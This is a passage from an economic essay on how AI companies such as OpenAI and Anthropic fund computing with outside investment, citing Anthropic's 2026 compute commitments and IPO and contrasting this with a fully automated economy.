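An industry can invest more than it earns if savers elsewhere supply the rest, just as a country can by borrowing abroad. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, describes leaked accounts showing that OpenAI had $34 billion in costs and $13 billion in revenue in 2025. Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

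Outside money also changes the best split. In the simple model with m at 1 and ε at 0.2, a company without outside money assigns 33 percent of its chips to research. If investors pay for another 50 chips, the best share rises to 42 percent, and if they pay for another 100, it rises to 50 percent, because the company depends less on current sales to expand.

Anthropic has relied less on outside money so far. By late October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, Mowshowitz reports, and its cash flow was positive in the first half of the year. But it had committed to spend about $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, half of it by the end of 2030. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 to $175 billion in expected computing payments outside that total. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's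 S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time.

Technology shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, which tested this dependence on investors. 吕 reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion instead of the $2 trillion they had expected. Anthropic warned that some of its suppliers needed loans to build data centers, so tighter credit could delay its computing capacity or make it more expensive. About $214 billion of its commitments depended on conditions such as suppliers' financing, finished sites and permits.

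Investors kept funding AI companies, however. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed at just over $97, although US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. That 17% gain implies an offer price of about $83, above the range of $70 to $78 in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier. The fall made investors more selective and lowered some valuations, but it was too mild to show what AI companies would do if outside money ran out.

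### Differences from a fully automated economy

The share of computing that goes to development differs from the reinvestment rate in the growth formula. Buying more chips adds to a company's capital, K, while developing a better model raises what each chip produces, A. A company that used all its chips to serve customers could still be reinvesting heavily if it spent the revenue on more chips. Epoch AI's GATE simulation covers both kinds of investment for the whole economy.

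AI companies also depend on other industries for chips, power plants and construction crews, and on outside savers for some of their money. A fully automated economy would have to supply all of these from its own output.

Households also still use wages to pay for much of what AI companies sell, either directly or by buying from companies that use AI. Without wages, the share of chips that served people would depend on how much income people received from ownership or public transfers.
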